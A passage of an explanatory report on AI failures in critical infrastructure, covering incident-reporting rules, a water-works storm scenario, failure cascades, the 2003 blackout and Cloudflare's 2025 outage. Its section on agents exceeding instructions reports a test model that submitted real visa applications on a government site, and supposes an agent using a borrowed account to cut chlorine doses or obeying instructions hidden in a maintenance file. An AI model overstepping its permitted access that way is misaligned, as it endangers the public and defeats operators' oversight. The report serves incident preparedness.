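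Whether an event must be reported to NERC depends more on its effect on the grid than on its cause. A control centre that loses one AI forecast still has its ordinary instruments, so it has nothing to report. If a bad forecast leads to a large enough loss of supply, the company must report the loss.

The reporting requirements under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) are the least settled. Congress passed the act in 2022, but it does not bind anyone until CISA issues a final rule. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, and cites a security executive's estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA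 Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still pending on 10 November. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far it differs from the 2024 proposal.

The proposal covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority", which does not seem to include the failure of a model that the company installed and nobody tampered with. According to Mascellino, CISA's new reporting form has questions about malicious software, deception of staff, hacking and insider threats, none of which describes a model's error about a storm. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily.

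When an incident triggers several reporting deadlines, they rarely match. A single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, says that officials have paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the new CIRCIA rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Utilities can't check how well it fits until the text is public.

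Most of these deadlines also start when somebody knows or believes that something is wrong. A company with poor monitoring learns of its incidents later, so its reports are due later, and the deadlines alone give it no reason to improve its monitoring.

### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

An AI agent that does something nobody asked for is harder to fit into existing rules than a familiar fault such as a wrong forecast. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the submissions were made in May and August, that the department processed none of them, and that Anthropic itself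 reported the episode to the government. A new White House task force responded that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a way for them to do so.

The next day, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling such cases. It uses the term "super intelligence" agents for systems that combine at least one generative model with tools for acting on their own. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures meant to limit its task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the organisation running the agent nor an attacker told it to act. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable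 or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

The definitions extend to physical equipment, because one of the agencies' examples is an agent that manipulates actuators in unauthorised ways. They would not cover the dosing model in the storm, which performed its authorised task badly. But they would cover the water works' pump-failure prediction agent if it used its borrowed engineering account to cut the chlorine dose and spare a worn pump. If an engineer discovered that the account allowed this before the agent did it, the works would arguably have had a near miss. If the agent obeyed instructions that a hacker had hidden in a maintenance file, the incident would be an ordinary cyber attack, and the reporting deadlines that apply only when there is an attacker could start.

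Under the last three practices, organisations should coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10). They should prepare by following earlier practices, which include setting criteria for judging how severe an incident is, rehearsing their reporting, and opening a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. The agencies list severity scores among the areas that need more work, so two companies could still classify the same event quite differently.

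Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. There is a good case for this, because the practices are voluntary and NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, adding that they may also apply to deployers. Suppose that a developer's test agent strays into a water company's control network. The company would rely on the developer to notice, judge the action significant and find the right person to call. The developer's reporting channel would help only if the company's engineers already suspected an AI agent and could work out whose it was. The agencies do at least list affected parties first among the three reporting practices, ahead of the government.

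It is also unsettled who should notify those affected when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May, which considered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In November, NIST was still listing the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the things to clarify. A water company can settle part of this itself. It has to ring the hospitals it supplies, whoever caused the problem, because the developer does not know which ones they are.

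### One night at the water works

Suppose the storm arrives in an EU country in 2029. The dosing model has no alarm for unfamiliar conditions, and the operator accepts its dose without comparing it with the table. Water takes about six hours to reach the far end of the network.

| Time | What happens | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:00 | The operator accepts a dose that is too low | Nobody knows |
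| Tuesday 04:00 | The residual at the far end drops below the legal minimum | An alarm alerts the operator |
| 04:05 | The operator switches the model off and sets the storm dose | Operator calls the process engineer and the shift supervisor |
| 04:15 | The engineer decides to add chlorine at a pumping station further along | Engineer instructs a technician, who repeats the figure back; supervisor gives the hospital a provisional warning |
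| 04:45 | A hand sample confirms the low residual | Supervisor wakes the water-quality manager |
| 05:00 | The manager concludes that people may have drunk unsafe water | Manager calls the health authority and the neighbouring water company |
| 05:45 | The health authority agrees to a boil-water notice | Company and authority send it to residents |
| 07:00 | The engineer saves the logs and a copy of the model | Company tells the supplier |
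| 11:00 | The supplier finds that the training data contained no storms | Supplier warns other customers with the same version |
| Wednesday 04:00 | The NIS2 early warning is due, if the incident qualifies | Company tells the national authority |
| Thursday 12:00 | Doctors link serious illnesses to the water | Company tells the supplier, then the AI Act authority; the supplier has at most 15 days to report |
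| Friday 04:00 | The fuller NIS2 notice is due | Company tells the national authority |

The new dose leaves the works at 04:05 but does not reach the far end until about 10:05. Extra chlorine from the pumping station may help some districts sooner. For everyone else, the notice at 05:45 offers protection for the last four hours and twenty minutes, which include breakfast. If the company had waited for the supplier's diagnosis at 11:00, properly treated water would already have arrived. (The notice would stay in place until samples from the pipes were clear.)

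The first legal deadline in the table falls almost 18 hours after the new dose reaches the last houses. A report made then can help the authorities, who may need to warn other companies or investigate, but it comes too late to help the people drinking the water on Tuesday morning.

Six hours passed before anyone knew there was a problem, which was longer than all the telephone calls took combined. A simple alarm for organic matter above the training range would have sounded on Monday evening, when the only person to tell was the operator.

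The company should have decided most of this in advance. CISA and its partners tell owners to cover AI failures in their incident response plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. Without such a plan, the supervisor would have spent part of the night working out whether the laboratory, the data team or the security staff should handle a low residual caused by a model.

### When is a warning worth sending?

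A warning that proves false has a cost, and the cost depends on who receives it. Leaving aside lost trust, a warning is worthwhile if

*p* · *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the problem is real, *H* the harm that the warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of sending and acting on it. Some invented but plausible figures for the water works show how much the threshold varies.

| Recipient | Cost of a warning | Harm it could prevent | Warn if the chance of a real problem is above |
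|---|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | €100 | €100,000 | 0.1% |
| Hospital | €5,000 | €500,000 | 1% |
| Whole town | €1 million | €10 million | 10% |

If a single low reading from a water analyser has a 5% chance of being real, that is enough to justify waking the engineer and giving the hospital a provisional warning at once, but not telling the whole town to boil its water. That can wait half an hour for a hand sample. Companies often leave notification to a senior manager, who makes a single decision once the facts are clear, so the hospital is told no sooner than everyone else.

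Lost trust is a reason to raise these thresholds. Residents who have boiled their water three times for nothing may ignore the fourth notice, and a regulator with thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. According to Mascellino, many commenters on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope. They have an interest in less paperwork, but they may also be right that an agency can receive more reports than it can use.

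The other reason for delay is legal exposure. The company's lawyers may worry that an early message will be used in court, especially if it blames the model or the operator before anyone has checked. The law removes some of this risk. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase the sender's liability. Poireault reports that CIRCIA would keep reports out of freedom-of-information releases and prevent their use as evidence in enforcement actions. But this protection does not cover the incident itself or what a company hands over under subpoena, and the proposed rule would require the company to keep related records for two years.

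Silence is usually the greater legal risk, because a company can argue that it could not have foreseen the bad dose but will find it much harder to explain why people were still drinking the water hours after its own analyser raised the alarm. The first message can leave the cause open: "Residual below the limit at 04:00, model switched off, boil your water." The AI Act allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

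The supplier may want to retrain the model that same morning to prevent the same problem at other works. Article 73 requires it to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If someone has told the supplier's other customers about the problem, they can switch the model off while they wait.

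## How does one component's failure spread to other systems?

The supplier's other customers run the same dosing model as the works where people fell ill, so a storm over any of them could lead to the same bad dose, even though they have their own rivers, pumps and operators and no pipe connects them to those works. Failures also spread in a more familiar way, called a cascade, in which one failure sets off the next. Cascades are much older than AI and have usually travelled along wires and pipes, but AI components give them more ways to spread.

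### Five routes

One system's wrong output can become another system's input. Suppose a model forecasts that a town will use 40,000 cubic metres of water tomorrow. A separate program schedules the treatment works to produce that much and keeps 8,000 in the tanks as a reserve. The next day is the hottest of the year, and people use 50,000. By the time the tanks are visibly low, the works cannot treat water fast enough to catch up. The town runs 2,000 short, and the highest streets lose pressure. The scheduling program worked correctly, but its input was wrong. The forecast's developers may even have known that it was unreliable in extreme heat, but the program received the forecast without that warning.

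A silent failure spreads when another system takes the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. For example, a gas company might let its controller raise the pressure in a pipeline only while a leak-detection model reports no leak. The model's link to the controller carries a 1 for a leak and a 0 for no leak. If the model crashes, the link may carry a 0 by default, and the controller raises the pressure in a pipeline that is no longer being monitored for leaks. The engineers could prevent this by letting the controller raise the pressure only if it has received a "no leak" message within the last minute, since a crashed model cannot send one.

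Sites that rely on one model, cloud service or update can fail together even if nothing passes between them. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer's count of at least 100 vehicles. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, and several drivers ran into the back of them. That explanation is unofficial; the police blamed a "system failure", and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause when some cars returned to the suburbs in August. Stopping may be reasonable for one car that loses its connection, but a hundred cars stopping at once can block a ring road.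 Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) counts this as the second mass robotaxi failure in under four months, after one in San Francisco.

In a feedback loop, a model's effects on the world alter the data it later learns from. Suppose a model flags pumps that vibrate strongly, and engineers replace the bearings of every pump it flags. Almost none of those pumps fail over the next year. The supplier then retrains the model on the plant's records, in which strongly vibrating pumps rarely failed, and the new version stops flagging them. As a result, the maintenance planner postpones their inspections, and the spare-parts store orders fewer bearings. Including repair records in the training data would avoid much of this, but they are often kept in a different database.

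A failure can also shift work suddenly onto people or backup equipment. Imagine a port with 40 driverless trucks and two remote operators, who need about three minutes to help a truck that gets stuck. On most days a truck asks for help every so often, and nobody waits long. Then fog comes in, and all 40 ask at once:

40 × 3 ÷ 2 = 60 minutes

The last truck waits nearly an hour, perhaps blocking a fire lane. Backup equipment has the same weakness, because a standby pump can replace one failed pump but not three. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a passenger who sat in a stationary car on the Third Ring Road for nearly two hours. When he called from the car's rear screen, the line repeatedly disconnected.

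### The blackout of August 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 involved ordinary software and no AI, but it is still the most useful precedent because investigators reconstructed almost minute by minute what the computers did and what the operators knew. The investigation's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people and about 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

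The fullest account of how such a failure spreads is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, from April 2004. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid. A regional body, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours.

MISO's state estimator was a program that combined thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. At about 12:15 it stopped giving usable results because it had the wrong status for a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the program's automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, to find the problem. He fixed it but forgot to switch the runs back on, and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40 that the runs were off, but the program then failed again because it had the wrong status for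 a second line. It was not fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

In FirstEnergy's control room, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. New data queued behind that event, and no further alarms reached the operators. Nothing warned them that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence as a sign that the grid was healthy.

At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software also failed. As designed, the system moved everything on that server, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff finished restarting the first server, and its diagnostics showed every program running. They thought they had solved the problem and did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.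 For part of the afternoon, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Pens on some paper charts drew straight lines, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

Meanwhile FirstEnergy was losing its main lines. At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line shut down after touching an overgrown tree, although it was carrying only 44% of its emergency rating. Its power shifted to the remaining lines, which grew hotter and sagged lower. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 while carrying 88% of its rating, and a third at 15:41 while carrying 93%.

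FirstEnergy's neighbours noticed the trouble before it did. American Electric Power (AEP), which owned one end of the third line, rang at 14:32 to say that the line had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not follow it up. AEP rang again at 15:19, got the same answer, and for a time treated its own equipment's reading as a "fluke". From 15:35, power stations rang to report strange voltages, and an operator at FirstEnergy suggested that it might be "somebody else's problem". FirstEnergy's computers were sending accurate data to AEP and MISO throughout, so both could in some respects see the company's grid better than its own operators could.

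At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. Three minutes later the shift supervisor told his manager that they appeared to be losing the system. By then smaller lines were overloading, and 16 of them eventually failed. At 16:05:57 the last major line into the area from the east shut down, because its protective equipment reacted to the heavy flow as if it were a short circuit. After that, lines and power stations across the region disconnected too quickly for anyone to intervene.

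Investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no equipment to do this automatically, and its operators did not try to do it by hand. The investigators thought it might have been too late by 15:46. If so, the operators had only about a minute to act after they understood the situation. The alarms had been silent during the 90 minutes when a warning would have helped them.

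### The rules that followed

ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) highlights the call for mandatory, enforceable reliability standards. NERC's standards were voluntary until a 2005 US law made them enforceable. NERC also ordered at least five days of emergency training a year for grid operators, with realistic simulations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wanted IT staff, too, to learn to recognise abnormal behaviour in automated systems and to know what information operators need in an emergency.

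A requirement to monitor the alarm system itself took much longer. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires grid companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of regional coordinators such as MISO. NERC's petition for these standards lists the 2003 blackout report among the documents behind them. A later NERC letter dates the federal energy regulator's order on them to 22 September 2016, 13 years after the blackout.

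One way to meet the rule is a "heartbeat" monitor, which receives a signal from the alarm program every few seconds and sounds an alert when the signals stop. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. A draft required an "independent" monitor, but NERC dropped the word for clarity and allows the monitor to be an application within the same monitoring system. At FirstEnergy, a monitor on the same server would have had 27 minutes to sound before the server failed, but it would have been useless if the server had failed first.

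The standard also requires grid companies to assess the quality of their data, for example by flagging values that have not changed for too long or that someone entered by hand. They must assess the quality of their analyses too, perhaps by comparing them with live measurements. That check suits an AI forecast better than a heartbeat signal does, because a model can send a heartbeat every few seconds and still be badly wrong.

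### Two monitors, one cause

FirstEnergy's backup server failed because the fault that had disabled the first server spread to it. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent components fail for the same reason.

Suppose a plant has two monitors watching for a dangerous condition, and each fails to detect it with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

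0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that 10% of each monitor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a dirty sensor that feeds them. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other 90% of failures are still independent, so the total is

0.001 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

The probability that both monitors miss a dangerous event is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent monitors. Out of 10,000 dangerous events, the pair would miss about 11 instead of one, although each monitor is as good as before.

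Engineers call the shared fraction beta. The next table shows how much it matters compared with other changes the plant could make.

| Arrangement | Chance that every monitor fails |
|---|---|
| Two monitors, nothing shared | 0.0001 |
| Two monitors, 10% of failures shared | 0.0011 |
| Three monitors, 10% shared by all | 0.0010 |
| Two monitors, 1% shared | 0.0002 |
| Good monitor plus a crude one that fails 5% of the time, nothing shared | 0.0005 |
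| Two monitors, every failure shared | 0.01 |

Adding a third monitor barely reduces the risk, because the shared cause disables that one too. Replacing one of the original two with a crude check more than halves the risk, even though the check fails five times as often, provided it fails for different reasons. At the water works, weighing the chlorine tank provides this kind of check on the delivered dose.

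Two copies of one model are close to the table's last row. They share training data and parameters, so they will normally give the same answer to the same readings. The second copy is valuable if a server breaks, but in a storm that the training data did not cover, both copies recommend the same low dose, and an operator who sees them agree may become more confident in it. A model from another supplier is better, but perhaps not by much if it was trained on the same river records or reads the same analyser.

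An owner can estimate how often both models are wrong at the same time by running them on old data. If each is wrong in 100 of 10,000 past hours and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about one of those hours. If both are wrong in 40, the second model is a poor check on the first. The test underestimates this overlap when the records contain few storms, because both models are most likely to fail in conditions that were missing from their training data.

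### An oversized file at Cloudflare

An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects much of the world's web traffic, shows how a failure can cascade through an AI component. The system involved was not a control system, but the company published an unusually frank account of the outage. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a machine-learning model scores every request on its network by whether it seems to come from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file listing the features it should consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to all its machines so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

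On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, and a query began to return duplicate rows. The query built a file listing the features that Cloudflare's bot-detection system uses to score requests. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the software on each machine could accept. On machines with the newer version of that software, the program that routes traffic crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many real people as well.

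For a while, good and bad files alternated, depending on which part of the database produced them, so the network recovered and then failed again. Engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare hosts its status page separately so that the page and the network don't fail together, but the page went down at the same time by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely. Engineers restored an old copy of the file at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the customer dashboard for most of an hour.

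The outage also affected services at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes' *The Internet Report* (2025). A plant engineer who used one of their models could therefore have lost access to it because of a database change at a company with which the plant had no contract. The fault lay in the supply of the bot model's input file, not in drift or a strange prediction by the model. Cloudflare had not checked that file as strictly as it would a file from an outside source, but now plans to do so.

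### When AI and infrastructure depend on each other

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky consider the same problem for whole sectors in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026). They argue that energy, transport and communications are coming to depend on AI, which itself depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. They also worry that investment is going to a handful of companies, and that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene or reverse course.

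A power failure could disrupt the system used to manage it. For example, a grid company's demand forecast might run in a distant data centre that draws power from the same grid and cooling water from a works whose pumps also need electricity. In a serious power shortage, the company could lose its forecast just when it has to decide which customers to cut off. Data centres have backup generators, and cloud companies can move work to other regions, so a short local outage should do little harm. Harm from a long or very widespread outage is harder to rule out.

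Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want owners and governments to act while changing course is still affordable. The comparison is a good one, but their claim that AI is already becoming essential may not yet hold in some control rooms. The tools that ERCOT listed in 2025, for instance, mostly advised operators. A grid company can run for a few hours without that advice, though this will be harder once it no longer employs the people who used to make the forecasts.

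In HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky had already called for mapping and stress-testing the systems behind AI. He used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and now works for a company that sells tools for managing supply-chain risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that the US government designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that this would give the sector access to federal security resources, but that choosing a lead agency could be difficult. Designation might make data centres safer, but it would not help a water company find out which of its suppliers depend on them.

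### Barriers and their costs

An owner needs an inventory to find shared causes of failure. The list of AI components that CISA and its partners recommend can reveal them only if it also includes what each component relies on, such as its sensors, cloud host and underlying model. For example, three products from three suppliers may all run in the same data centre. Gathering this information takes staff time, suppliers may be reluctant to answer, and the list goes out of date whenever a supplier changes hosts. An outdated list can mislead people, much as the wrong status for two power lines caused errors in MISO's state estimator.

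Limits on outputs take less work to build. A receiving system can reject a forecast that is outside a plausible range or has jumped too far since the last one. Designers also have to decide what the system does after rejecting a value. Cloudflare had a limit on the size of its file, but exceeding it crashed the program. If the program had kept the previous file and raised an alarm, most visitors might have noticed nothing. On unusual days, limits may reject the correct answer, as they could with the dose needed during a storm. They also let plausible errors through.

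An independent safety system has its own sensors, logic and power, and it acts regardless of what the AI component recommends. NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article for American professional engineers, argues that this arrangement still works where AI adjusts a process within limits that a local controller enforces. The article is less confident about AI that makes decisions those controllers were not designed to restrain, and it notes that the main safety standards do not address model drift.

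For the Ohio grid, a safety system could have cut off customers automatically when the voltage fell. The 1,500 megawatts that investigators had in mind were 2.4% of the load that the blackout eventually interrupted. Counting megawatts alone, and assuming that the cut would have worked, it was worth making if the chance of a cascade was above

1,500 ÷ 61,800 = 2.4%

At a threshold that low, automatic equipment could cut off people's power many times for each blackout it prevents. Someone also has to choose beforehand which districts will lose power and explain the choice to their residents.

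Isolation limits how far a failure spreads. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* recommends dividing networks into segments to contain the damage when an AI agent is compromised "or simply wrong". Owners can also install an update at one site before the others. If a supplier with 20 customers, each serving one town, tries each new version at one customer's site for a week, a bad version harms one town instead of 20, but the other 19 wait an extra week for a good one. Cloudflare sent its file everywhere at once because bots change their tactics quickly.

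Vehicles and machines can also keep enough control on board to manage without the cloud. After the Wuhan incident, Chinese officials completed a draft mandatory standard requiring driving systems to handle a lost connection by themselves, 凤凰网 reports. Owners can expect such losses, because a communications supplier can promise 99.9% availability and still be down for 8 hours and 46 minutes a year, according to a calculation in NSPE's article.

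Restoring the connection can be dangerous too. At the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia in 2023, driverless trucks lost contact with their central systems, and an excavator operator climbed out of his cab. The connection returned as he was on his way back, and a truck reversed into the excavator, but nobody was hurt.

Isolating systems too much would limit the spread of failures but also keep operators from helping each other. AEP could warn FirstEnergy only because the two companies' grids and data were connected, and an operator who had believed the first call would have had more than an hour to act on it.

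### When every party met its own standard

After a cascade, each company can often show that its own part did what it was supposed to do. FirstEnergy cleared trees from its lines on a five-year cycle, and a study for the investigation found its practices "within common or average industry practices", but also found that those common practices needed significant improvement. NERC had no standard for clearing trees at the time. The operators held valid NERC certificates but had learned little about emergencies from getting certified. MISO regarded its state estimator as still under development.

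These defences have limits. FirstEnergy also failed to tell its neighbours about lines it knew it had lost. A whole industry can fall behind, as Learned Hand held of the tug owners who carried no radios. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose" and places the responsibility on the organisations and people whose job was to keep the trees clear of the lines.

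The hot day at the water works is a clearer case, because the highest streets could lose their water without either supplier breaking its contract. Suppose the forecasting supplier promised to be within 10% of actual demand on 95% of days, and it was. The scheduling supplier promised enough water for demand up to 20% above the forecast, and its program would have delivered that. Demand that day was 25% above the forecast, which was over the scheduling supplier's limit, and the day was one of the 5% that the forecasting supplier's promise did not cover.

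Anyone who had read both contracts could have foreseen this. If the forecast may miss by more than 10% on 5% of days, it may do so on about 18 days a year. If half of those misses are too low, demand exceeds the forecast by more than 10% on about nine days a year, and no one has promised a limit on the excess. Only the water company had both contracts, so it should explain to the regulator why it connected the two products without asking what would happen on those nine days. It should have made one of its managers responsible for asking, because the teams that bought the forecast and the scheduler may each have tested their own purchase thoroughly and still missed the problem.

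This answer applies only when one owner has joined the parts. In Ohio the lines, alarms, neighbouring grids and regional oversight belonged to different organisations. MISO came closest to seeing the whole system, but investigators found that it lacked the clear responsibility and authority to act on what it saw. FirstEnergy, MISO and the neighbouring companies did not share a definition of an emergency. The investigators therefore asked NERC to define normal, alert and emergency conditions, and to state who must do what in each.

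## Who takes over when the system fails?

After the 2003 blackout, investigators wanted grid companies to state in advance who must do what in an emergency. The owner of an AI component needs a similar statement, because the person allowed to stop the component is often not the person who understands it, and one of them is probably asleep when a failure happens at night.

The response has six steps, which overlap in practice. At the water works, where the water-quality manager is the model owner, authority and knowledge might be divided like this:

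| Step | Who has the authority | Who has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the failure | Operator | Operator, but also laboratory staff, IT staff, neighbouring companies and customers |
| 2. Stop or isolate the AI component | Operator for the model; plant manager for network connections | Operator for the process; control engineer for what else uses the model's output |
| 3. Move to the fallback | Operator for the dose table; shift supervisor for running the works by hand | Staff who have run the works by hand |
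| 4. Preserve evidence | Water-quality manager | Control engineer and supplier |
| 5. Find the cause | Water-quality manager, or the regulator if people fell ill | Supplier for the model; process engineer for the river and the plant |
| 6. Authorise the restart | Water-quality manager | Process engineer, supplier and operators |

### Noticing the failure and stopping the component

The first person to notice a failure often has no power to act on it. In 2003, neighbouring utilities rang FirstEnergy about its failing lines, but its operators did not follow up. A water company could make such calls harder to ignore by requiring operators to take a hand sample after any outside report of low pressure or odd-smelling water, even if the screen looks normal.

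Operators can't be relied on to notice a failure first. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports a survey of industrial sites by the SANS Institute, a cyber security training company. Operators noticed 20% of the cyber incidents that respondents reported, while dedicated monitoring tools found 38%. Those tools are meant to detect intruders and may not detect a model that is wrong when there has been no intrusion.

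How staff stop an AI component depends on what it can do. If it only makes recommendations, the operator can stop it by refusing its output. If it sends set points to a controller, someone has to block them. If an AI agent has accounts elsewhere in the plant, closing its window does little until an administrator suspends those accounts. Staff can go further and cut network connections or shut down the process.

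The operator should be able to take the smaller actions, such as switching off the model, without asking a manager. If the works treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour and it takes 20 minutes to reach a manager at night, about 333 cubic metres of badly treated water enter the pipes during the wait. Mistakenly switching off a model that is working properly only wastes some chlorine.

Cutting a network connection to stop an intruder is risky because it may also cut off readings from distant pumping stations. The security staff may not know that the pumps need the connection, and the operator may not know that an intruder is using it. In a review of the year's fieldwork, SANS instructor Dean Parsons (2025) writes that delays in real incidents and exercises often come from uncertainty over who leads containment and who may isolate control systems. The control engineer could list the connections that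 the plant can safely lose. The security staff could then cut those at once but would need the engineer's agreement to cut any others.

### Moving to the fallback

The fallback can be simpler automation, manual control or a safe stop. With simpler automation at the water works, the ordinary controller keeps driving the pump while the operator looks up the dose in the table. With manual control, people also work the pumps and valves.

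A waterworks can stay safely shut only as long as its stored water lasts. If the tanks hold 6,000 cubic metres and the town uses 1,000 an hour, that is six hours, or less if some of the water must be kept for firefighting. Somebody has to decide well before then whether to restart with equipment that may be unreliable or let the town run out of water.

The shift supervisor has the authority to order manual control, but the order achieves little if nobody on the shift has worked the pumps by hand for two years. In that case the supervisor should choose a fallback that the people present can carry out, even if another is better in theory, and call in someone more experienced.

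### Evidence, cause and restart

Restarting a model can erase the evidence of what went wrong. The operator wants the model back in service, but an investigator needs its exact state at the time of the bad dose, and only the control engineer may know which records a restart deletes. Nobody should leave a dangerous model running to protect evidence, so the simplest remedy is to have the system automatically save a copy of the model and its latest inputs whenever anyone switches it off.

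If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier holds the evidence about its own product. Even if the water company has the right to see that evidence, it may be unable to stop an overnight update from overwriting it unless the contract obliges the supplier to freeze everything on request.

With a saved copy of the model, the company's engineers can rerun it on the readings recorded that night. Suppose the model recommended 1.8 milligrams per litre when the river needed 2.4. If the copy also recommends 1.8, the model did what its developers had trained it to do, and the engineers can check the training data next. If it recommends 2.4, something was different that night, such as the model's version or a figure that changed between the model and the screen. The engineers can then raise the reading for organic matter step by step. If the recommended dose hardly changes, the model has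 not learned how to respond to a storm.

The supplier is usually best placed to interpret these results, but it has an incentive to conclude that the storm was exceptional. The process engineer can check that conclusion against the river records. If the supplier and the engineer disagree, the company should record both explanations, since a regulator may later have to choose between them.

The water-quality manager authorises the restart, probably under pressure from colleagues who want the savings back. The manager needs to know what caused the failure, whether the repaired model gives a safe dose for that night's conditions and for other storms, and who will watch it in its first weeks back. If nobody has found the cause, the model could return for use only in ordinary river conditions. The process engineer should have to agree in writing. A manager who overrules the engineer may be right,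 but must answer personally for that decision.

The operator also has to confirm that the restarted system works. FirstEnergy's IT staff saw every program running after their restart and thought the problem was over, but the control room alarms were still frozen.

### Can people run the plant by hand?

This sequence assumes that staff can manage without the AI component, and perhaps without the central control system too. Many companies do not know whether their staff can. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the main result of a survey of 696 practitioners that SANS published in November 2026. Only 15% thought their sites could fully sustain safe production by hand beyond 48 hours, 34% thought they could partly do so, and 40% could not say.

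Senior security executives seem much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Of these, 62% expected to manage temporarily on manual controls and 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems. Hinton cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not disclose how many executives replied. The executives' question was also easier, because a plant that loses its office network may still have a working control system.

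Even so, the executives' confidence seems to rest on little practice with the people who would do the work. According to Zorz, they said that office IT security staff must attend 83% of their incident exercises, while plant managers and frontline engineers and operators must attend only 58%. Under those rules, a company can rehearse for years without finding out whether the night shift knows where the manual valve is.

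Forty-eight hours is also a modest test. In 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months. A crew that can run the system by hand for a weekend may be exhausted long before an outage of that length ends.

Manual capacity often depends on a few people. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Many plants still seem to rely on veteran employees' skills, which Bainbridge expected the plants to lose.

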